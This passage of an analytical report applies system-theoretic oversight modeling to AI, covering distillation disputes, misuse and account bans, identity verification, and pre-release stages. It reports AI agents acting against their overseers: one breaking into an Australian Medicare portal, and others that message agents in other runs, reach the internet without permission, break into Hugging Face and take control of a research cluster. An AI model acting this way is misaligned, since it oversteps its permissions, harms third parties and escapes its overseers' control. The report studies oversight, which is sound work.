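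The EU can avoid both errors by asking whom it can bind. Hospitals, banks and companies that sell fine-tuned AI models in Europe belong inside its oversight model, just as American firms, including those that build on Chinese weights, belong inside Congress's. An anonymous person who uploads altered weights belongs in the environment. The site that hosts the upload may belong inside, since it has an address and can remove the file, although removal only slows the file's spread and does not affect copies people already have. The Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads an AI model, not the hosting site, as its provider, so new duties for hosting sites would probably need a separate legal basis.

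For people left outside the system boundary, the analyst should write an interface assumption, which states what the analyst assumes about an actor the oversight model doesn't include. Here, the assumption might be that someone will remove the AI model's safeguards soon after its weights become public. A developer that accepts this has to test the AI model without its safeguards before releasing the weights, and keep the weights private if that version is too dangerous.

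## Foreign developers in national oversight models

Most foreign developers have offices, customers and a government that can give them orders, but that government is not the one whose oversight is being modeled. They are easier to find than a person who anonymously uploads altered weights, whom no government can control.

An analyst can leave such a developer in the environment, like the wind at the chemical plant. The model owner then assumes that a dangerous AI model will arrive from abroad, and prepares for it. The analyst can also draw the developer as a process that the owner partly controls through trade and market access. The control actions are things like export licences, conditions of sale and closed accounts. Finally, the analyst can draw the developer as a peer, under the legislature and regulators of another state, with whatever channels connect the two governments. Each choice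 leads to different hazards:

| Position in the diagram | Hazards the analyst can list | What the diagram leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Banks and hospitals run software with flaws that a foreign AI model can find | How the owner's decisions affect the developer |
| Partly controlled process | A foreign developer is copying an AI model's abilities, and the company that runs the model doesn't know | The other government that gives the developer orders |
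| Peer under another state's controllers | Two governments are dropping safety checks because each believes the other is about to; a developer knows that its agent broke into computers abroad and has told nobody there | Very little, but the owner can change only its own half |

The racing hazard in the last row can arise simply because two governments have wrong process models of each other, even if neither is reckless. The two officers over Iraq made a similar mistake when each thought the other was tracking the helicopters.

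### Washington and copied capabilities

The foreign developers that matter most to Washington are Chinese, and its main complaint about them is distillation. Distillation means training an AI model on the answers of a stronger one. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen further. Reuters described the project in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Distillation is legal in itself and common in many countries, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

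In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies think the Chinese government likely knew. They describe a grey market of middlemen, called "transfer stations", who pass on requests so that the American developer can't see where they come from. The developer could close these accounts at once, but its process model represents them as belonging to ordinary customers.

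The agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses as much as it can. They also recommend comparing records with cloud platforms and resellers, because the Chinese companies spread their requests over many suppliers. Finally, they advise developers to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the copying less useful.

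The last remedy could become an unsafe control action. If a developer wrongly suspects a hospital, the hospital gets worse answers without being told. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer has no reason to run such checks, so it is less likely to notice the altered answers than the companies the developer wants to fool.

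A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. This only partly supports the charge of a double standard, because using weights that a company has published is different from hiding behind middlemen to get around its terms.

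The more important question for an oversight model is how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese AI models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. The agencies side with the official, calling distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They list the American models that each company copied, but the list can't show how good the Chinese models would have been without the copying. Some of its dates are also odd. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 came out. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain the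 discrepancy.

Copied abilities can also spread beyond the company that copied them. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarises another Reuters review, which found Chinese military researchers using American models' outputs to train their own specialised systems. Those systems run locally, so the American developers cannot observe or stop them.

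Modeling the Chinese companies as a partly controlled process suggests remedies that American developers can carry out, while modeling them as peers adds the controllers in Beijing. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but contain no instruction to distil American models. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended the technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. The two governments therefore have a channel, but so far they have used it for complaints rather than to share information about what the developers are doing.

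### Chinese weights in American products

Chinese AI models also enter the United States openly, as downloads. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated this for seven months and published a joint report in November. They examined Airbnb, the food delivery firm DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these firms used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. According to the committees, American businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

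The committees' Republican chairmen compare this to Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that the two companies' equipment threatened American networks, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a business can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that others buy without knowing where the model came from.

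The comparison works well for feedback but less well for dependence. Nobody can replace a component without knowing where it is, and the committees' proposed list of the AI models inside each product would supply that information. On dependence, the chairmen note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements. But a company that has already downloaded the weights can keep running them. It would lose future versions and corrections, which would affect it more slowly than a supplier switching off a service.

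The chairmen's most alarming evidence concerns a different hazard, cyberattacks that use Chinese models. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company the agencies call Z.AI, could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars. The chairmen also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

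The report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure. Such a ban could reduce the risk of hidden flaws in American products, but it would do nothing about the banks' problem, because an attacker can use Zhipu's model whether or not DoorDash does. An analyst working for Congress should therefore place American companies that build on Chinese weights inside the boundary, where Congress can require them to disclose and test what they use. Attackers who hold the same weights abroad belong in the environment, and the hazard they exploit is software that its owners have not repaired in time.

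The report is a political document by two chairmen who want to restrict Chinese technology, and part of its evidence is in a classified annex. Their claim that China's models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity rests on an example with a gap of about five months. The public release of the weights is the bigger change, because it gave every attacker the ability at once.

### Canberra and the missing feedback link

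To Australia's government, the American company OpenAI is a foreign developer, and it proved to be a dangerous one. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal run tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later wrote that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

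Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. They make it possible to see where the feedback got stuck:

| Stage | Dates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team finds and documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI informs Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
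| The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials | From 10 September | 9 days |

OpenAI sent its message at 2.42am to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox and spent the following days confirming that the flaw was real.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects minor. On 10 November his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which it has not released. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another suggests a criminal offence for companies that fail to take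 reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their AI models. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting cybersecurity incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models.

If OpenAI had been obliged to report within 24 hours of documenting the breach, the prime minister's office would have heard after about 64 days instead of 92. A reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Shortening that period requires better monitoring inside OpenAI, which the Australian government could demand as a condition of doing business in Australia but would find hard to check. The last nine days were within Australia's control, and a staffed contact point for AI developers could remove most of them without any new law.

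An analyst who put OpenAI in the environment would find only that the portal had a flaw and needed a patch. Treating OpenAI as a partly controlled process would lead the analyst to the planned regulator. The peer version also raises the possibility that American authorities might have warned the Australian government. Even if California had received a report of the breach under SB 53, the law would not have required it to tell a foreign government. American lawmakers could create that duty much more easily than Australian lawmakers could, but they have less reason to because the victims were Australian. An oversight model for Congress that counts only American losses would leave out the breach entirely.

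OpenAI has since cooperated. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures. This suggests that a mid-sized state can influence a foreign developer that cares about its reputation. It would be unwise to expect the same from a company with less to lose.

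### Market access and its limits

The EU already has the kind of link that Australia lacked. Under Article 54 of its AI Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before supplying a general-purpose AI model there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

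The representative is mostly a feedback channel, since it can't order the developer to change anything. The Commission puts pressure on the developer through fines and its power to take an AI model off the market. A developer will usually accept European rules if it earns more in Europe than the rules cost it, so the EU, with about 450 million people, has far more leverage than Australia, with 28 million. Companies sometimes then follow the strict rule everywhere because separate versions are expensive, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. The rest of the world gains little if a separate European version is cheap to make.

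The threat of exclusion also depends on the developer having something to sell. A company that gives its weights away loses less from being excluded, and the Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from appointing a representative unless the models pose systemic risk. If a developer's terms clearly exclude Europe but a European firm builds the model into a product there anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat that firm as the provider. This sensibly moves the duty to a firm the EU can bind, although that firm may know little about how the original developer trained the model.

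The Act does not reach other cases. It doesn't cover military uses, so it could not restrain a foreign army that distils a commercial AI model. An attacker in a third country can use downloaded weights against a European bank without entering the European market. An agent in a foreign company's internal test can break into a European server even if the company has never had a European customer. In these cases, the foreign actor belongs in the environment of the EU's oversight model, and the EU has to rely on its own defences and on whatever foreign governments are willing to do.

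### Do domestic limits only move the risk abroad?

Opponents of limits on American developers often argue that China would build the same dangerous AI models a little later. In September the leaders of the largest developers similarly said that none of them could slow down alone. Both arguments assume that the rival is part of the environment and that the owner's decisions don't change its pace.

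A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose American developers will reach some dangerous capability in 12 months and Chinese developers 6 months after them, and Congress orders a pause of *P* months. Let *c* be the share of the American delay that carries over to the Chinese developers, because they copy American models or learn from American research. Then:

American arrival = 12 + *P*

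Chinese arrival = 18 + *c* × *P*

If the rival's pace is fixed, *c* is 0. After a 12-month pause, the Chinese developers arrive in month 18 and the Americans in month 24. The world has gained six months to prepare, but the United States has lost its lead. If *c* is 0.5, both arrive in month 24. If *c* is 1, the Americans still arrive in month 24 and the Chinese in month 30. In general, the Americans stay ahead as long as the pause is shorter than 6 ÷ (1 − *c*) months. That limit is 6 months when *c* is 0, 12 months when *c* is 0.5 and 30 months when *c* is 0.8.

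The dispute about distillation is largely about *c*. If the security agencies are right that copying is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, *c* is high, and an American pause would slow China considerably. Anyone who accepts the agencies' advisory therefore has a reason to doubt that American limits would only give China the lead. If the people who spoke to Reuters about engineering and algorithms are right, *c* is lower. Zhipu's model is some evidence for their view, because it approached the abilities of Mythos Preview even though Anthropic had not released that model to the public.

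The formula is most reliable for short pauses. In a long pause, Chinese developers would run out of things to learn from existing American models and have to rely on their own research, so *c* would fall. What Congress limits also matters. A ban on releasing new models would stop Chinese developers from copying them, while American developers would keep improving them in private.

There is also plenty of evidence that rivals respond to each other's policies. Reuters presents distillation partly as a way for China to offset American chip restrictions. Congress has in turn advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Beijing has threatened countermeasures. These responses to pressure or competition count against treating a rival as fixed, but they don't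 show that a rival would restrain itself if the other side did.

In arms control, countries have sometimes matched a rival's restraint and sometimes secretly ignored it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear tests in late 1958, and the pause lasted almost three years before the Soviet Union ended it. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning them but secretly expanded its own programme. Other countries could detect most nuclear tests from a distance, but they could not see inside a Soviet laboratory. Large training runs are like nuclear tests because they need big data centres that outsiders can find, while distillation and small experiments are much easier to hide.

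An analyst working for Congress should therefore draw China's developers as peers when studying a domestic limit, and include what each government can observe about the other. The analyst should also record the assumed lag and value of *c*, with a date, and lower *c* if Chinese developers start reaching new capabilities before any American company has shown them.

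## End users: misuse as an outside disturbance or as behaviour to be controlled

Some people use AI models to try to commit fraud or break into computers. An analyst can treat this misuse as an outside disturbance, which occurs at a rate the developer doesn't affect, or as behaviour that changes when the developer bans accounts, checks identities or makes users afraid of getting caught. The same question arises about a rival developer's pace, which may or may not respond to what Congress does.

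### How to tell whether misuse is a disturbance

Control engineers describe how a system changes with a formula:

x′ = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the state of the system now and x′ is its state one step later. The controllers' actions are u, the disturbances are w, and f is the rule that combines them. A disturbance affects the state but does not depend on u. For a thermostat, the outdoor temperature is a disturbance, because turning on the heating doesn't change the weather. Misuse is a disturbance only if the developer's actions don't affect how much of it there is.

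Suppose malicious users hold *M* accounts with a developer at the start of a month. During the month, the developer finds and bans 80% of these accounts. Half of the banned users return with a new account, and 20 newcomers arrive. The number a month later is:

M′ = 0.2M + (0.5 × 0.8M) + 20 = 0.6M + 20

The number of accounts, M, stops changing when M = 0.6M + 20, which gives M = 50. If identity checks halve the return rate, the equation becomes M = 0.4M + 20, and M settles at about 33.

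A model with a fixed disturbance can't show this gain. When there are 50 malicious accounts, the developer bans 40 a month and 40 new ones appear, half of them from returning users. An analyst could record this as a constant inflow of 40, so that M = 0.2M + 40, which also gives 50. The two models fit the present equally well but disagree about the future:

| Policy | Malicious accounts if the inflow is fixed | Malicious accounts if the model includes returns |
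|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 50 | 50 |
| Ban every malicious account each month | 40 | 40 |
| Identity checks that halve the return rate | 50 | 33 |

With a fixed inflow, identity checks look like a waste of money. Once the model includes returns, they do more good than perfect detection.

These numbers are invented, but real users respond to controls. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator returned within days. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a probably Russian influence operation also returned, and companies that distilled American AI models through user accounts replaced the accounts they lost. Users also respond to stronger safeguards. A researcher planning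 experiments on a dangerous flu virus used only Anthropic's weakest models because the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that this greatly limited how much Claude could help.

Some of the response is only displacement. The virologists' platform began sending more permissive AI models the requests that Claude would refuse. If the 17 accounts that disappear in the example move to a competitor, total misuse stays the same even though the developer sees less of it. A developer that owns the oversight model could easily miss this. Congress should count misuse across all the developers it can bind.

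### How STPA handles deliberate attackers

William Young and Nancy Leveson extended STPA to security in 2013, under the name STPA-Sec. They start with the losses, as in ordinary STPA, and ask which states the system must avoid to prevent them. Security specialists often start instead by identifying attackers and their techniques, then look for a defence against each technique. Leveson's slides, *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, define hazards and vulnerabilities the same way and count both accidental and intentional losses.

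The main difference comes when the analyst looks for causes. If the hazard is that someone without authority is directing an AI agent inside a power company's network, an administrator may have given a colleague the wrong permissions, or an intruder may have stolen a password. STPA-Sec adds the intruder to the list of causes and has the analyst check whether someone could have falsified the feedback that would reveal the problem. One requirement, such as making access expire unless a manager renews it, can then protect against both the mistake and the theft.

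Treating misuse as a worst-case disturbance doesn't require a forecast of who will attack, which helps with users the developer has not identified. Assuming the worst is more realistic for an attacker, who looks for the weak point, than for wind, which usually blows somewhere harmless. If a safeguard fails at random once in 1,000 attempts, an ordinary user who makes one risky request has a 0.1% chance of getting through, but someone who tries 1,000 times has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting through at least once.

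Treating every user as a worst-case attacker works badly, because the only AI model that is safe under that assumption is one that refuses nearly everything. It makes more sense to model known accounts by how they respond to controls, and to reserve worst-case assumptions for undetected attackers.

*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises the original method for leaving out security problems that do not threaten safety, such as breaches of confidentiality. This omission matters here because a developer that watches its users more closely also stores more of their private conversations. An analyst should therefore list loss of user privacy alongside the losses that misuse could cause.

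### What developers can observe

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every half-year. The table combines figures that Anthropic (2025) released in February, that Anthropic (2025) released in August, and that Anthropic (2026) released the following January:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
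| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

These figures don't measure the number of criminals, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or signing up from a country it doesn't serve, and one person can hold many accounts.

The number of bans is also poor evidence of how well detection works. If the developer in the worked example found only 40% of malicious accounts each month instead of 80%, the number of such accounts would settle at 100. Misuse would double, but the developer would still report 40 bans a month. A regulator would also need an estimate of the return rate and a test of how many planted malicious accounts the developer catches.

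In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's apparent intent and skill, the AI model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample can't show how common such misuse is.

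The results suggest that looking for experts, or for users who employ many attack techniques, would miss many dangerous users. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28). One espionage group received the maximum score of 100 after using 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack with little human direction.

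Other misuse is invisible in any single conversation. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and that these personas talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so investigators could recognise the deception only by looking at the whole operation.

In biology, even seeing a user's whole operation may not reveal their intent. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science. The same experiment can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientist may not know which. Many researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its case studies meant harm. It concludes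 that automatic filters cannot reliably identify intent in such work, and that developers should offer the strongest biological capabilities only to users they have vetted.

A developer also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own service. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), malicious users seldom keep to one platform and may use different AI models for different tasks. The part a developer sees is sometimes very revealing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts whose users ran false online personas and had ChatGPT polish their work reports. In other cases the first clue comes from another company. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the investigation of a scam network in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp. An oversight model should therefore show the channels between companies as feedback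 links and include the effects of a warning that arrives late or goes unread.

### Checking who the user is

Because requests often reveal little about intent, developers have started to check the people who make them. OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers can apply for a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

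Anthropic has a similar programme. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cyber work, because an attacker can exploit the same flaw that a defender wants to repair. Approved users face fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target for a decision |
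|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised simulated attacks | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

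Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Most participants must also let Anthropic retain their data so it can monitor for misuse.

In control terms, the checks let the developer treat users differently instead of applying one filter to everyone. They also make bans more effective, since a person can't replace a verified identity as easily as an email address. That would lower the return rate in the worked example. The checks might also reduce the number of newcomers, because some people will not attempt a crime under their own name. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their checks in detail but don't give return rates from before and after introducing them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

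An identity check shows who opened an account, but that person may later turn malicious or lose control of it. Anthropic found that a criminal had attacked other organisations for about three weeks using an API key (a password that lets software use an AI model) stolen from a company. The verification programme requires participants to replace such keys at least every seven days, which would have cut the attack short. OpenAI may also limit access to its more permissive models where it can't see how customers use them. Both companies therefore use identity checks to supplement monitoring.

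### Hazards of putting users inside the boundary, and of leaving them out

Once users are inside the boundary, the analyst can list wrongful exclusion as a hazard. For example, a security team may lose access to an AI model while fighting off an attack, or an innocent person may lose an account and have no effective way to appeal.

Wrongful exclusion is likely because malicious users are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users are malicious, and a filter flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 malicious users and 9,990 innocent ones, so if the developer banned everyone flagged, about 92% of those banned would be innocent. Asking flagged users to verify their identity does less harm, although some will have no suitable document or won't want to share it.

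Anthropic's appeal figures allow a rough estimate of how many bans were mistaken. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans on appeal. If users who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, about 47,000 bans would have been mistaken. The true number is probably between the two, since innocent users have more reason to appeal. This estimate relies on Anthropic's own appeal decisions, which no outsider has checked.

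*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (Van de Meer, 2026) describes a milder form of exclusion. A filter flagged a session in which Van de Meer, a German security specialist, was working, and a weaker AI model took over. The filters examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user could trigger one with a document somebody else wrote. Van de Meer applied for verification and got access the same day.

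The software did tell van de Meer about the switch. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic had agreed to notify people when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns. Without a notice, the user has a false process model. A programmer might believe that the strongest available model had found no flaw in a program when a weaker one had checked it.

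Users can also be excluded for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government barred all non-American users from Anthropic's strongest AI models on security grounds, and Anthropic halted access. Such a ban may keep some attackers out, but it can't encourage anyone to behave better, because good behaviour doesn't restore access. It also shuts out foreign defenders. Even without a ban, developers have great power over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

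The main argument against putting users inside the system boundary is that it encourages more surveillance of them. Analysts who find that feedback about users is poor will tend to recommend collecting more, and there are always more conversations to read. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. A security firm can weigh that trade, but someone asking an AI model about an illness or a divorce may not know they are making one.

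Including users can also shift blame onto them. If each user has a duty in the diagram to use the AI model responsibly, a developer can cite that duty after an accident, much as carmakers once blamed bad drivers. Ordinary users can't inspect the model or change its safeguards, so they have little means of fulfilling it.

Leaving users outside the system boundary avoids these problems. The analysis works without identifying users, and the developer has to make the AI model reasonably safe whoever uses it. The drawback is that an analyst who treats misuse as a fixed disturbance has no reason to ask how a banned operator was able to return within days, or who should have prevented it.

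For a developer that owns the oversight model, a good compromise is to put accounts inside the boundary and give the duties to the developer. The developer can suspend an account under its contract, so the account is a process it partly controls. The diagram should show a notice and an appeal channel running back to the user, and limits on how much data the developer collects and how long it keeps it. Undetected attackers stay in the environment under worst-case assumptions, as do people who run downloaded weights, whom the developer can't observe. A legislature can draw a wider boundary, because criminal law also binds people who have no account.

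### Honest mistakes and over-reliance

Bans and identity checks don't stop a doctor from trusting a wrong summary. An identity check would only confirm that the user is a doctor, and the threat of a ban can't deter doctors from an error they don't know they are making.

Someone who makes an honest mistake usually has a faulty process model. For example, an employee might ask an AI agent to delete old files without realising that it can reach the company's shared archive. Better feedback and a way to recover would help, so the agent could list the files before deleting them and keep copies for a month. Leveson generally argues that people's errors are largely a product of the system they work in, so engineers should change the system rather than blame the operator. On this view, the developer and the deployer are responsible for making those changes.

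Over-reliance develops more slowly, often because the AI model is good. Suppose 10% of a model's medical summaries contain an error, and a doctor checks every summary and catches nine errors out of ten. Errors remain in 1% of summaries. The developer then reduces the error rate to 2%. The doctor now finds so few errors that she starts checking only a quarter of the summaries, so she catches 22.5% of the errors. Errors now remain in 1.55% of summaries (2% × 0.775), which is more than before the model improved.

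The doctor's checking depends on how reliable the AI model is, so it is not an outside disturbance. An analyst who assumed a fixed rate of human error would predict that the better model made patients safer. Worst-case reasoning is less useful here than with attackers, because the doctor isn't looking for the system's weak points. The hospital can measure how often she misses an error and plan around the average. It can't rely on the number of corrections she makes, because that number falls both when the AI model improves and when she stops looking. A second doctor who checks a random sample of the summaries could tell the hospital which has happened.

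## When the oversight model starts: training, internal use or public release

By the time a doctor gets access to an AI model, the developer may have been training and testing it for months, and the developer's own staff may already use it every day. The analyst therefore has to decide when the oversight model starts, as well as whom it includes. An oversight model that starts at public release, the most obvious point, leaves out much that can go wrong earlier.

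### Six stages and who controls them

Training produces the AI model's weights. Testing measures what the model can do and how it behaves. In internal deployment, the developer's staff use the model for real work, often to write code or run experiments. Limited access makes it available to selected customers, and release makes it available to everyone else. At withdrawal, the developer stops offering the model.

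| Stage | Who can act | Main feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Research managers, security staff | Training measurements, network logs, monitors that read the AI model's reasoning |
| Testing | Evaluation and security staff, outside testers if the developer invites them | Test results, security alerts |
| Internal deployment | Managers who grant access, staff who set tasks | Logs of the model's actions, staff reports |
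| Limited access | The developer, selected customers, sometimes a government | Customers' reports, misuse monitoring |
| Release | The developer, deployers, regulators | Usage data, incident reports, outside research |
| Withdrawal | The developer, if it kept the weights | Few new reports, and almost none about downloaded copies |

These stages overlap because developers test during training and keep testing after release. Some AI models never reach the later stages. Almost everyone who can act in the first three stages works for the developer. A cloud provider could cut off the computing power, but it rarely knows what the chips are doing. An oversight model that begins at release therefore omits the period with the fewest outside controllers.

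Starting the oversight model at public release also omits most of the decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they want developers to record the earlier ones that made it inevitable, such as which tests to run and which incidents to classify as minor.

Internal deployment can itself be a safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which the company first gave to a limited number of staff. They saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI then paused access and used the failures to design new tests. The staff provided useful feedback, but they were also the first people exposed to the failures.

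### Hazards before release

At least three hazards are hard to express in an oversight model that begins at release:

- Someone without permission can copy the weights of an AI model that the developer has not finished testing.
- AI models are changing the design of their successors faster than anyone can check the changes.
- An AI model that no customer can use is able to reach other organisations' computers.

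A thief who steals weights before release may get an AI model without the safeguards the developer planned to add. The developer also knows less about what the thief has, because it hasn't finished testing the AI model. An oversight model that starts at release could include the theft of a released AI model's weights, but it would have no controller to protect the weights of earlier versions.

The hazard in AI-assisted research builds gradually. If a developer's AI agents propose 20 changes a week to how it trains its next AI model, and its staff can properly check only 15, adopting all 20 would leave 60 unchecked changes after 12 weeks. Reviewing them would take the staff four more weeks. An outside evaluator who first sees the new model at release can test how it behaves but may not learn that the backlog exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish both how long they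 take to build and how long they take to check, which would reveal such a gap.

Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, made an early argument for starting before release in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They expected developers to use their best AI models internally to speed up AI research, with little outside scrutiny. They feared that people could lose control of a system that helps build its successors, and that one company could gain great power before the public or government noticed. This was mostly a forecast in 2025, but direct evidence for the third hazard, harm by an unreleased system, emerged the following summer.

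### The incident of May to July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in, described earlier, involved an AI model that OpenAI never meant to sell. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July and added a week later that the most capable model involved was an internal research prototype. OpenAI's full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives most of the dates below. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports the alert of 27 June, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's message of 17 July.

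| Date | Occurrence | Detection or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for agents in other runs | |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI notices such access in late May |
| 27 June | Agents are moving around OpenAI's network | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage | OpenAI opens a security incident |
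| 8 July | Agents regain internet access after OpenAI's repairs | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack; OpenAI contacts it as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Agents gain control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert starts an investigation, which links OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

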